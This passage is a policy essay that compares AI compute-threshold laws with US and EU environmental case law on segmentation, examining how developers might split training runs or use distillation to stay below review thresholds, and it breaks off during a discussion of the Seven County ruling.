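# Splitting AI development to stay below review thresholds, and the rules against it

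## Review triggers, training compute and how models are built from earlier models

A review trigger is the condition that makes review of a project or a model mandatory. US environmental law has used such triggers since 1970. For example, a federal agency that plans a dam must study its effects in detail if they are likely to be significant, but can move on quickly if they are minor. Governments have more recently written triggers for artificial intelligence, and most are based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A developer whose model passes 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, depending on the jurisdiction, has duties that don't apply to developers of models trained with less compute.

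A review threshold gives people a reason to stay below it, and one way is to divide the work. An agency can plan a long highway as several short ones, each with modest effects. An AI developer can spread training over several runs, start from an existing model, or release improvements in steps too small to count as a new model. Environmental lawyers call it segmentation when one project is divided into parts so that no part triggers full review on its own, and US courts have developed rules against it. How far those rules carry over to AI depends first on how the AI triggers work and how developers make models.

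### Why laws count compute

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, define a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. One of their examples from outside AI is the Clean Air Act, which requires a permit for certain kinds of plant that can emit 100 tons of a pollutant a year. They acknowledge that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold draws a line at one point. A plant that can emit 99 tons is about as polluting as one that can emit 101, but only the second needs a permit.

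For AI, a legislature could base the threshold on something more closely tied to the danger than compute, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill or its number of users. But test scores are available only once the model exists, and user numbers only after release. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a rule about handling training data is hard to impose on a developer who learns after deployment that the rule applied. Developers can estimate compute in advance because they have to budget for it. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission therefore expects a company to estimate its compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate crosses the EU's threshold, the company has two weeks to notify the Commission, whether or not training has finished. California's statute, which the legislation database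 AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also covers a person who has begun training a model and intends to use enough compute to cross the state's threshold.

Compute also leaves evidence that outsiders can check afterwards. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, lists this among compute's main advantages. Checking requires access to records of what the chips were doing, which the developer or its cloud provider usually holds. Without that access, the company decides for itself whether the law covers it. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York that left this decision to companies and was followed by widespread "null compliance".

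For a dense language model, one in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, the Commission's guidelines give a standard approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training run. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Passing the token forward through the network takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backward to see how each parameter should change takes about four more. The Commission's worked example is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12), or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters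 would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 4.2 trillion tokens, and 10^26 after about 42 trillion.

A second method estimates compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission estimates this way that a model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, at half their peak speed, used about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Companies may use either method, so long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. That margin is wide enough to matter for a developer aiming to finish just below a threshold.

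Neither method determines which operations to count. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* finds no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most estimates include only the final pretraining run, not the earlier test runs or later refinements, though some laws use a broader count.

Compute is also a rough proxy for danger. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, and the article cites estimates that these improvements have had the same effect as doubling the compute budget about every nine months. A small model trained on biological data can be more worrying than a much larger general one. For these reasons, both the article and the California report would use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. That seems right, but a model that the filter misses may never get that closer look.

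### The thresholds in December 2026

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the first compute threshold in October 2023, with reporting duties at 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order on taking office, but the figure survived in state law. The thresholds now on the books are these:

| Law | Threshold | Start date | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and mitigate risks; report serious incidents; secure the model |
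| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | 1 January 2026 | Publish a transparency report; report safety incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP, alongside other criteria | 22 January 2026; fines mostly deferred for at least a year | Identify, assess and mitigate risks |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | 1 January 2027 | Close to California's, with faster incident reports |
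| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | 1 January 2027 | Close to California's, plus yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028 |

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, unless its provider persuades the Commission otherwise. The provider's duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. A lower figure of 10^23 FLOP helps identify general-purpose models, whose providers have lighter duties, mainly about documentation and copyright.

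In California, developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report when deploying it or a substantially modified version, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of risk from using their models internally. New York uses the same compute and revenue thresholds but requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois also uses the same compute and revenue thresholds, according to American Legal Blogger.

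Sources describe South Korea's threshold differently. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) describes it as a cumulative 10^26 FLOP. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* lists compute together with the use of state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights, so a large training run alone may not meet the threshold.

None of these laws makes a developer wait for a regulator to approve a model. New York came closest with a bill, passed by its legislature in June 2025, that would have banned the deployment of models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed the ban, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Illinois forbids a covered developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file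 and has paid a fee, but this only registers the company and involves no judgment on the model. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) reads the three state laws as a choice of transparency and reporting over substantive limits on development. The federal executive order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

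For now, developers gain fairly little by staying below a threshold. They avoid some cost, some publicity and the risk of a fine, which in California cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The current rules include no veto, so a law that required approval before training or release would give developers a much stronger reason to divide their work.

### Pretraining, continued training and distillation

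Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its general abilities. The model's parameters, also called weights, start at random values. The developer runs trillions of tokens of text through the network, has it predict each next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the weights encode grammar, facts and a good deal of skill at reasoning and programming. The Commission treats the start of this large run as the beginning of a model's lifecycle, though smaller experimental runs may come before it.

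Continued training starts from the weights of an existing model and takes several forms. In continued pretraining, the developer trains the model on more text of the same general kind as before. In fine-tuning, the developer uses a smaller set of examples of some desired behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer may be the company that made the original model or a different one that downloaded its weights. Either way, the new model benefits from all the computation that went into the original weights. The new run can use little compute and still change the model a great deal. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that many techniques applied after pretraining improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and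 some as much as a twentyfold increase.

Distillation transfers abilities from one model to another without copying weights. A developer collects the outputs of one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, to reproduce them. The outputs may be finished answers, worked solutions, or the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run, and it can become far more capable than it would have with the same amount of training on ordinary text. The student's training run does not include the compute used to train the teacher, so laws have to specify whether any of that compute counts. Bommasani and colleagues list distillation among the practices that complicate compute accounting.

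Developers combine these methods. A company might pretrain one large model, improve it by reinforcement learning, distill it into three smaller ones and fine-tune each for different customers. A compute threshold has to apply to a particular model, but the Commission acknowledges that such processes make it "difficult to clearly delineate a model".

### How environmental review works under NEPA

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1 January 1970, requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of proposed "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". These can include projects that an agency builds, funds or permits. Some routine kinds of action fall under a categorical exclusion and need no detailed study. For others, the agency can write a fairly short environmental assessment to find out whether the effects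 would be significant. If not, it issues a finding of no significant impact and goes ahead. If so, it must prepare a full environmental impact statement, which describes the expected damage, the alternatives and any resources the project would permanently use up. The agency consults other agencies on the statement and publishes it.

NEPA does not forbid harmful projects. The Supreme Court held in *Strycker's Bay Neighborhood Council v. Karlen* (1980) that the act imposes no duty to favour the environment in the final decision, so an agency may proceed with a harmful project once it has properly described the damage. Courts have given the law its force, because opponents of a project can sue an agency for skipping an impact statement or writing a poor one. According to the *National Environmental Policy Act* page of the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), agencies have often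 lost such suits and had to halt the project until they complied. Like the AI laws, NEPA requires study and disclosure but leaves the decision with whoever proposed the project. However, it binds government agencies rather than private companies, and it carries the threat of a court-ordered halt, which the AI laws do not.

Under the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a full environmental impact statement takes much more work than an environmental assessment, so an agency has an incentive to split a large project into parts that each look insignificant alone. NEPA practice therefore includes tests for when separate projects belong in one review, such as whether each would be worth building without the others. AI law similarly needs an aggregation rule to specify which training runs, models or developers to count together before applying the threshold.

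That rule can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose the developer of the earlier example's 400-billion-parameter model trains it on 42 trillion tokens in two runs of 21 trillion, with the second starting from the weights that the first produced. Each run uses about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Neither would reach a 10^26 threshold applied to each run separately, but the finished model would exceed it under a law that added the runs together. Now suppose the developer uses that model as the teacher for a student with 30 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens. The student's own run takes about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, well below even the EU's threshold, but adding the two earlier runs would put it above every threshold in the table.

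## How NEPA decides that several projects are one

NEPA has no numerical threshold like 10^26 FLOP. Its trigger is a significant effect on the environment, and significance is a judgment about the action's size and location and what it would disturb. Since agencies and courts can't compare two projects' combined total with a number, they first have to decide whether the projects are one action.

In *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2014), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, said that an agency improperly segments its review when it divides "connected, cumulative, or similar federal actions" into separate projects and so misses their true scope and impact. Those three adjectives come from regulations issued in 1978, but the idea behind them is older and began with road projects.

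### The highway cases

American states in the 1970s planned long highways but built them a few miles at a time, as money came in, so it was unclear how much road one impact statement should cover. In San Antonio, Texas, a planned expressway ran through city parks. The Secretary of Transportation approved the stretches on either side of the parks and left the one through them for further study. In 1971 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, held in *San Antonio Conservation Society v. Texas Highway Department* that the Secretary could not split the road this way. Once both ends had been built up to the parks, a later study of the middle would have had little effect on the route.

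Over the decade, courts settled on criteria for when an agency may review a stretch of road alone, and the Federal Highway Administration later wrote them into its regulations. The stretch must connect logical end points ("logical termini") and be long enough for a broad look at environmental effects. It must have independent utility, meaning that drivers could use it and it would be a reasonable use of money even if nobody improved any other road in the area. It must also leave open the alternatives for other reasonably foreseeable improvements.

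A road that stops in an empty field has no logical end point, because stopping there makes sense only if someone extends it. A bridge with no road on the far side has no independent utility. The San Antonio stretches might have passed both tests, since local drivers could have used them, but building them would have fixed the route of the middle section and so ruled out alternatives.

In *Taxpayers Watchdog v. Stanley* (1987), a case about a subway, the D.C. Circuit listed another criterion, whether the segment irretrievably commits federal money to closely related projects. The planners had given up a long line for a shorter one. The court let the agency review the shorter line without considering what the city might build later.

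These criteria are easier to apply to a road between two cities than to a network of roads around one city. *Coalition on Sensible Transportation v. Dole*, which the same court decided in 1987, concerned the widening of about sixteen miles of Interstate 270 outside Washington. The judges found logical end points unusually hard to identify there, because 45 percent of the traffic neither began nor ended its trip at the ring road, a possible end point. They also noted that every part of a highway network helps traffic on the other parts. If mutual benefit were enough to join projects, no road project would have independent utility. Two projects can therefore benefit each other and still be separate under NEPA, and joining them requires showing some kind of dependence.

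### The 1978 regulations

The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office that NEPA created, issued regulations in 1978 for all federal agencies. It rescinded them in 2025, but courts decided the cases below under them. The central provision told agencies which actions to consider together when they set the scope of an impact statement. The judges quote it in full in the Ninth Circuit's *Great Basin Mine Watch v. Hankins* (2006), a case from the federal appeals court for the western states. Under it, actions are connected if they:

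- automatically trigger other actions that may require an impact statement;
- cannot or will not go ahead unless other actions come before them or at the same time; or
- are interdependent parts of a larger action and depend on that larger action for their justification.

Any one of these is enough, and the agency should then discuss the actions in the same statement.

Cumulative actions are proposals whose combined impacts are significant, and they belong in one statement even if none of them needs the others. In *Blue Mountains Biodiversity Project v. Blackwood* (1998), the Ninth Circuit treated five logging projects as cumulative actions. They lay in one watershed, and the Forest Service had developed them as part of a single strategy for the forest's recovery.

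Similar actions share a feature, such as timing or geography, that makes it useful to study them together. The rule for these actions was less strict. An agency "may wish" to cover them in one statement, and should do so when that is the best way to assess the combined impacts or the alternatives.

Another provision of the same regulations barred an agency from avoiding a finding of significance by calling an action temporary or by "breaking it down into small component parts". This mattered because the provision on scope mentioned only impact statements, and an agency that split a project and found each part insignificant would never have had to write one. The D.C. Circuit also applies the provision on scope to environmental assessments, so an agency has to combine the pieces before it decides whether the whole is significant.

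### A logging road and the timber it served

According to Hapke (1985), *Thomas v. Peterson* was the first case in which an appeals court interpreted the rules on connected actions and cumulative effects. It is also an especially clear example of segmentation.

The Ninth Circuit's *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985) concerned a gravel road that the US Forest Service planned in the Jersey Jack area of Idaho's Nezperce National Forest to reach timber it meant to sell. The area had no roads and lay between two protected wildernesses, in a corridor that federal wildlife officials had identified for the recovery of the endangered gray wolf. The Forest Service wrote an environmental assessment of the road alone, found no significant impact, and announced in February 1981 that it would build the road. By the end of June 1982 it had assessed and approved two timber sales, and it assessed a third before the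 case began. Each of these assessments covered one sale, left out the other sales and the road, and found no significant impact. The Forest Service was thus about to open the area to logging without an environmental impact statement on any part of the work.

Landowners, ranchers, hunters and conservation groups sued. The trial court sided with the Forest Service. It treated the case as being only about the decision to build a forest road, and thought that a statement that also covered the timber sales would require "needless speculation".

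The appeals court reversed on this point. It found that the sales could not go ahead without the road, and that the Forest Service would not have built the road without the sales. *Thomas v. Peterson*, a case summary from AASHTO, the association of state highway officials, reports that the agency's own files confirmed this. A regional official had written that upcoming sales would depend on the early completion of parts of the road.

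The court also rejected the argument that the timber sales were too speculative to study. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), the judges noted that the sales were definite enough to justify building a road and that the agency had already assessed three of them. An agency can't easily use future timber to defend the cost of a road and then call the same timber too uncertain to study.

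The Forest Service also argued that it could study the combined effects later, when it planned each sale. The court thought that would be too late. Once the road was built, only timber sales could recover most of its cost, so the money already spent would weigh in favour of every sale. The Forest Service might then approve logging that it would have rejected if it had considered the road and the timber together at the start. I think this is the best reason for the doctrine, because it holds even if every later review is honest and thorough.

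The court ordered a single impact statement on the road and the sales. It also held, under the Endangered Species Act, that construction should stop until the agency had studied the effect on wolves.

An access road doesn't always count as part of the project it serves. In *Sierra Club v. Bureau of Land Mgmt* (2015), the Bureau of Land Management had reviewed a road across federal land separately from a wind farm, and the Ninth Circuit accepted that the two were separate. Unlike the loggers in Idaho, who had no other way in, the developer could have built the wind farm without the road, which was also useful for other reasons.

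### Four upgrades of one pipeline

The Forest Service knew from the start what its road was for. *Delaware Riverkeeper* was a harder case because the pipeline company may have had no overall plan when it began.

Tennessee Gas Pipeline Company owns the 300 Line, which carries natural gas from western Pennsylvania to New Jersey. In 2010 almost all of its eastern part was still pipe 24 inches across, the size laid in the 1950s. Over the next three years the company laid 30-inch pipe alongside it and connected the two. It applied to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses interstate gas pipelines, for four separate projects:

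| Project | New pipe | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 300 Line Project | About 130 miles in eight sections, leaving seven gaps | Approved May 2010, complete November 2011 |
| Northeast Supply Diversification Project | 6.8 miles, filling one gap | Application November 2010 |
| Northeast Project | 40 miles, filling five gaps | Application March 2011, approved May 2012 |
| MPP Project | 7.9 miles, filling the last gap | Application December 2011 |

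FERC assessed the Northeast Project without considering the company's other three projects and found no significant impact. Environmental groups had objected from the beginning that the company was avoiding closer scrutiny by dividing its upgrades. By their count, the Northeast Project cleared 265 acres of forest, and the four projects together permanently deforested 628 acres.

FERC replied that each project stood alone because each added capacity that the company had sold to particular customers. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument. FERC's own policy requires a pipeline company to show that a new project can pay for itself, so Tennessee Gas had to sign contracts before it could build anything. If contracts were enough to prove independent utility, the company could have sought separate approval for each hundred yards of pipeline. The Northeast Project also had no customers of its own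 in any physical sense, because gas does not enter or leave the line between the new sections. It flows through all of them on its way to New Jersey.

The finances also supported treating the projects as one. The 300 Line Project added 350,000 dekatherms of capacity a day (a dekatherm is roughly a thousand cubic feet of gas) with about 130 miles of pipe. The Northeast Project added 636,000 with 40 miles, nearly six times as much per mile, because Tennessee Gas had already paid for the more expensive work, as FERC acknowledged in its own order. Tennessee Gas had also agreed with one customer of the 300 Line Project to adjust that customer's rate if a cheaper project followed. The court concluded that even if the Northeast Project had utility, it was "plainly not independent utility."

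FERC's only argument about end points was that none was more logical than another, and it relied on the Interstate 270 case. The court answered that this reasoning would let FERC approve a pipeline in one-foot sections. Unlike a highway network, which has junctions where traffic enters and leaves, this pipeline had a single beginning and a single end.

The court also considered timing. Tennessee Gas said that when it started the 300 Line Project, it did not know it would go on to rebuild the whole line. The court accepted that this might be true but focused on what FERC knew while it was reviewing the Northeast Project. By then the 300 Line Project was under construction, and for part of the review FERC was also considering the other two applications. The connections were plain, and the objectors had pointed them out. A plaintiff therefore doesn't have to prove that anyone divided a project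 to escape review, or even that anyone planned the whole thing in advance.

The same reasoning helps a company that waits between projects. The court said that if the 300 Line Project had gone into service ten years earlier, the gap would have supported treating the projects as independent, because each would have worked by itself for a long time. The judges did not set a minimum gap, which would have been easier to apply but would also have made it easier for companies to plan around the rule.

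The objectors won, but the ruling helped them less than one might expect. It came in June 2014, after the company had built the pipeline, and the court sent the matter back to FERC for further study. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed that FERC had to reconsider the projects' combined effects, but she would not have ruled on segmentation. Several of the projects were complete, so she thought the ruling could have no practical result beyond a more thorough study of those effects.

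### Two gold mines that stayed separate

In March 1997 Newmont, a mining company, asked the Bureau of Land Management for permission to expand its South Operations Area, an open-pit gold mining and ore-processing complex near Carlin, Nevada. The expansion would disturb 1,392 more acres. A month later Newmont proposed Leeville, a new underground mine some miles away, with five shafts about 2,500 feet deep. It planned to truck Leeville's ore to a mill at the South Operations Area. The Bureau wrote a full impact statement for each project and approved both in 2002.

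Two environmental groups argued that the projects were connected and needed a joint statement. Both projects had full statements, so neither had fallen below the threshold for requiring one. The dispute was over whether the Bureau should have studied the projects and their alternatives together.

The Ninth Circuit applied the independent utility test and found the two projects separate. Leeville needed a mill, but the mill already existed and the Bureau had permitted it in 1993. That mill could process the ore and existing disposal sites could take the waste, so Leeville could have gone ahead without the new facilities in Newmont's proposed expansion. The plaintiffs did not claim that the expansion needed Leeville. The court compared the mines to a resort and golf course in an earlier case, each of which would have benefited from the other but could have existed without it.

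The opinion states the test in two slightly different ways. It first calls two projects independent if each would have gone ahead with or without the other, and a few lines later if one of them might reasonably have gone ahead without the other. The difference matters when only one project depends on the other. Suppose Newmont had proposed a new mill to serve a dozen mines, and Leeville had nowhere else to send its ore. The second version would treat the two as independent, because the mill could go ahead without Leeville. But under the regulation, an action is connected if it "cannot or will not proceed" without another, and Leeville could not proceed without the mill. The court did not have to choose between the versions, because it found that neither project depended on the other.

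Judge Sidney Thomas dissented on this point. He argued that the expansion was simply more of the South Operations Area, and that Leeville could not function without that area's mill. It would be irrational, he said, to dig up some 18 million tons of material with nowhere to process it. He also pointed out that the Bureau had been inconsistent. It refused the public's request for more than 60 days to comment on the expansion, reasoning that the plan only enlarged an existing project, yet it treated the existing project and its enlargement as two different things when opponents asked for a joint review with Leeville.

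I think the majority had the better reading of the test, which compares the proposals now before the agency. But the dissent found a real weakness in it. The test leaves out any facility the agency has already approved, however much the new proposals rely on it. A company that builds the shared facility first can later add projects one at a time, each dependent on the facility but not on the other projects. There was no finding that Newmont had done this on purpose.

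The plaintiffs also offered a notice from Nevada's environmental regulator. They said it showed that the state and Newmont had treated Leeville, the expansion and another Newmont project as one project for a water permit. The courts declined to admit the notice because the plaintiffs had not shown that the state's criteria had any bearing on NEPA, so the mines could be one project for the state permit and still be separate projects under NEPA.

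### Cumulative effects and legitimate staging

Although the plaintiffs lost on connected actions in *Great Basin*, they won on cumulative effects. The two arguments are easy to confuse, partly because the regulations used "cumulative" for both actions and impacts. The rules on connected and cumulative actions determined which proposals had to share a review. An agency also had to analyze cumulative effects within each review, however many proposals it covered. This meant describing the impact of its project when added to "other past, present, and reasonably foreseeable future actions", whoever was responsible for them.

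The analysis thus covered many projects that could never have been part of the same proposal. Another company's mine, or a mine that opened decades ago, isn't a connected action, but its dust and waste still count as part of the setting for a new mine. The D.C. Circuit expects an agency to identify the area the project will affect, the project's expected impacts there, the other actions that affect the same area, the impacts of those actions, and the overall impact if all of these accumulate.

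The Bureau fell well short of this in Nevada. Apart from a detailed study of groundwater pumping, its statement on the expansion dealt with the region's other mines mostly through a generic map and three tables. The Leeville statement covered the combined effects on air quality in five sentences, with no figures for any mine. It did not discuss the combined effects of sludge disposal because, the Bureau explained, nobody had yet determined how toxic the sludge was. The Ninth Circuit found both statements inadequate. Newmont's projects could stay in separate documents, but each document had to properly assess the project's effects combined with those of the region's other mines.

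In *Delaware Riverkeeper*, FERC lost on both grounds. It had said that the impacts of the other pipeline projects were temporary and "separated by time and distance" from the Northeast Project, although the new sections joined end to end and the company was building them in quick succession. Judge Laurence Silberman, who joined the main opinion because of its emphasis on timing, thought cumulative effects were the stronger ground for the decision. A plaintiff who relies on them doesn't need to prove that one project depends on another.

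Still, a good account of cumulative effects does not fully replace a joint review. The Supreme Court reasoned in *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976) that an agency can compare different courses of action only if it considers the pending proposals together. Even if FERC had described the effects of all four pipeline projects in its assessment of the Northeast Project, it would have had no chance to consider a different route or design for the whole line, because much of the new pipe was already in the ground.

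People also mistake legitimate staging for segmentation. Large projects often come in phases because money, demand or engineering knowledge arrives over time, and an agency can't study phases that nobody has designed yet. In *Wetlands Action Network v. US Army Corps of Engineers* (2000), the Ninth Circuit let the Corps review only the first phase of a development that would fill wetlands. Nobody had finished planning the later phases or obtained approval for them, and the first would be useful without them. The court drew on a test from *Trout Unlimited v. Morton* (1974), under which phases belong in one statement if it would be irrational, or at least unwise, to undertake the first without the rest. This is much the same as the test for highways, which is whether a sensible builder would go ahead with one part alone.

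The 1978 regulations also gave agencies a formal way to work in stages, called tiering. An agency would write a broad impact statement on a whole programme, then a narrower one on each part, relying on the broad statement for general matters. Properly done, tiering is close to the opposite of segmentation, because the agency looks at the whole programme before committing to any part.

The Forest Service had promised something like this in Idaho. In its 1974 impact statement on timber in the Nezperce forest, the agency did not examine individual areas, but said it would write a plan and an impact statement for each and leave roadless areas undeveloped until then. It wrote ten of these plans, but none for Jersey Jack. It then switched to a single new plan for the entire forest, which was still unfinished when the road case reached the appeals court. Meanwhile, it approved the road. Staged review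 often goes wrong this way, because the broad study leaves the details to a later study that is never done.

### A European case with numeric thresholds

The trigger in European environmental law is more like those in the AI laws, because much of it depends on numbers. The European Commission's *Environmental Impact Assessment of Projects* (2022), a booklet on court rulings, explains that the EU's directive always requires an assessment for some types of project. For many of these, the directive gives a size, such as a runway of at least 2,100 metres or at least 10 kilometres of four-lane road. For other types, national governments may decide case by case or set thresholds of their own. A developer could stay below the 10-kilometre figure by splitting an 18-kilometre four-lane road into two projects of nine kilometres each.

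In *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered thresholds that Ireland had set under an earlier version of the directive. Ireland required an assessment for new forests of more than 70 hectares, and its thresholds were 100 hectares for reclaiming land and 50 for extracting peat. Smaller projects needed no assessment, wherever they were.

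Ireland did have an aggregation rule for forests. An applicant had to count any adjacent land that it had planted, or that others had planted on its behalf, within the previous three years. A company that planted 60 hectares one year and 60 more next door the year after would have to count both, but two companies that planted 60 hectares each would not have to count each other's land. Pettigo Plateau, one of the Commission's examples, is an intact bog of about 2,097 hectares. On the arithmetic alone, thirty developers could have covered it in trees without a single assessment. The wording also seems to let a single developer avoid the rule by waiting three years between plantings.

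The Commission also cited actual cases. In the Burren, a limestone landscape rich in rare plants and archaeological remains, a survey found 59 recently reclaimed sites that averaged little more than four hectares each but totalled 256 hectares. At Clonfinane Bog, peat extraction began in 1994 on an area below the threshold. No one asked about an assessment until 1996, when the works covered more than 50 hectares. Ireland had at least 49 peat companies and did not deny that no peat project had ever been assessed.

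Ireland argued that the Commission had not proved that anyone had abused the thresholds, and that a theoretical possibility of abuse did not make them unlawful. The CJEU held that the Commission did not need such proof. The fault lay in the wording of the Irish rules, and a directive meant to prevent damage would make little sense if the Commission could complain only after the damage was done. The court ruled that a government exceeds its discretion if its thresholds in practice exempt every project of some type, unless all the exempt projects taken together are unlikely to have significant effects. This rule applies to a government that sets a size limit and does nothing to stop people from avoiding it by "the splitting of projects".

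The court used the word "splitting" loosely. It saw a failure of the threshold both when one developer divides a plantation into parts and when dozens of landowners each clear a few hectares for pasture. Only the first is splitting in the ordinary sense, although the clearings also destroy the limestone. A court applying NEPA would probably treat the two cases differently. The parts of one plantation might be connected actions, but each clearing in the Burren was useful to its owner whatever the neighbours did, so the clearings would have independent utility. A plaintiff challenging the clearings would have to rely on cumulative actions or cumulative effects instead, and could do so only if a federal agency had some part in the clearing.

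The duty also fell on a different party. In the American cases, the agency reviewing a project had to combine the pieces, and a court checked its work afterwards. In the Irish case, the government that wrote the threshold had to anticipate splitting and guard against it. The court did not prescribe how, and left open how many years to look back, how close two sites must be and whether to count projects with unrelated owners together.

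A 1997 amendment partly addressed the problem. When national authorities decide whether a project of the second type needs an assessment, they must now consider its "cumulation" with other projects, whether they decide case by case or set thresholds. Under the directive, an extension to a project on the mandatory list automatically needs an assessment if the extension meets the size threshold by itself. A smaller extension can still need one if it may harm the environment.

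## Limits on joining projects: timing, authority and deference

US courts have limited joint review in three ways. An agency doesn't have to study a project that nobody has proposed yet, or one it has no power to control. When the boundary between two projects is debatable, a court will usually accept the agency's choice. The timing limit dates from 1976. The Supreme Court greatly strengthened the other two in May 2025, a few weeks after the White House withdrew the regulations on connected actions.

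### Projects that nobody has proposed

In the early 1970s energy companies were eager to mine the coal of the Northern Great Plains, which cover parts of Wyoming, Montana, North Dakota and South Dakota. The federal government controlled much of the coal, so the companies needed leases and approved mining plans from the Department of the Interior. The department wrote impact statements for several individual projects. The Sierra Club and other groups sued in 1973 to demand one for the whole region. According to *NEPA Off the Top*, a commentary on the case, they argued that a comprehensive review was necessary to assess combined effects and to keep the government from unintentionally closing off alternatives.

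The Supreme Court rejected the demand for a regional impact statement in *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976). Officials had proposed local actions, such as particular mines, and a national leasing programme with its own impact statement, but nothing for the region. They had begun three studies of the region's resources, which the appeals court took as a sign that they "contemplated" a regional plan. The Supreme Court read the studies as background research and added that contemplating a plan would not trigger review anyway, because the act requires a statement only when an agency makes a recommendation or report on a proposal.

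The court also reasoned that, without a regional plan, nobody could predict how much coal mining there would be, so a regional statement would have been little more than another study of possible scenarios.

But *Kleppe* also supports joint review. If several proposals with combined effects on a region are pending before an agency at the same time, the agency may have to study those effects together. The Supreme Court left it to the agency to judge whether the proposals are closely enough related, and allowed courts to overturn that judgment only if it is arbitrary. The Court did not find the department's judgment arbitrary.

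The objection to this limit is that an agency has considerable control over when it has a "proposal". If the department never adopted a regional plan and approved mines as applications came in, it might never have to study the region as a whole. The appeals court had tried to prevent this with a test for when an agency must start work on a statement. The test would have weighed how likely and imminent the plan was, how much information was available, how severe the damage might be, and whether the agency was already making commitments that ruled out alternatives. The Supreme Court found no basis for such a test in the act.

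Before *Kleppe*, the D.C. Circuit had required a broader review. According to *Comprehensive Planning Under NEPA*, it held that the Atomic Energy Commission had to study its breeder reactor programme as a whole, not just issue separate statements on each test facility and demonstration reactor. The two rulings are compatible, since the commission was running a single programme and the Interior Department had no regional one. But together they give an agency a reason not to adopt an overall plan, even where one would be wise.

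### Projects that the agency does not control

In *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004), the Supreme Court held that an agency is not legally a cause of an effect it lacks the authority to prevent. The argument for this rule is that environmental review exists to inform a decision. If an agency must approve a project whatever the review finds, additional review can't change the outcome.

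It was less clear what kind of power an agency needed. FERC, the pipeline regulator, has no say over the power plants that burn the gas. But in *Sabal Trail* (2017), the D.C. Circuit told FERC to consider the plants' carbon emissions, reasoning that FERC could take them into account when it decided on the pipeline.

The Supreme Court took up this disagreement in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A group of Utah counties wanted an 88-mile railway to connect the Uinta Basin to the national rail network, so that trains could carry the basin's crude oil to refineries in other states. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railway lines, wrote an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. Glicksman (2025) explains in a commentary on the ruling that the board acknowledged the line could lead to more drilling in Utah and more refining on the Gulf Coast,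 but did not discuss those effects in detail.

The D.C. Circuit found this inadequate in 2023 and overturned the approval. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025), the court reasoned that the board could have turned the railway down if the environmental harm outweighed the benefits, and that the railway's undisputed purpose was to expand oil production. The court concluded that the board had to consider the effects of more oil production, even though it did not regulate oil.

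On 29 May 2025 all eight justices who took part voted to reverse. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, held that the board did not have to study the effects of projects "separate in time or place" from the railway, even if those projects are foreseeable, and even if they would never happen without the railway. Kavanaugh also relied on the board's lack of authority over oil wells and refineries.

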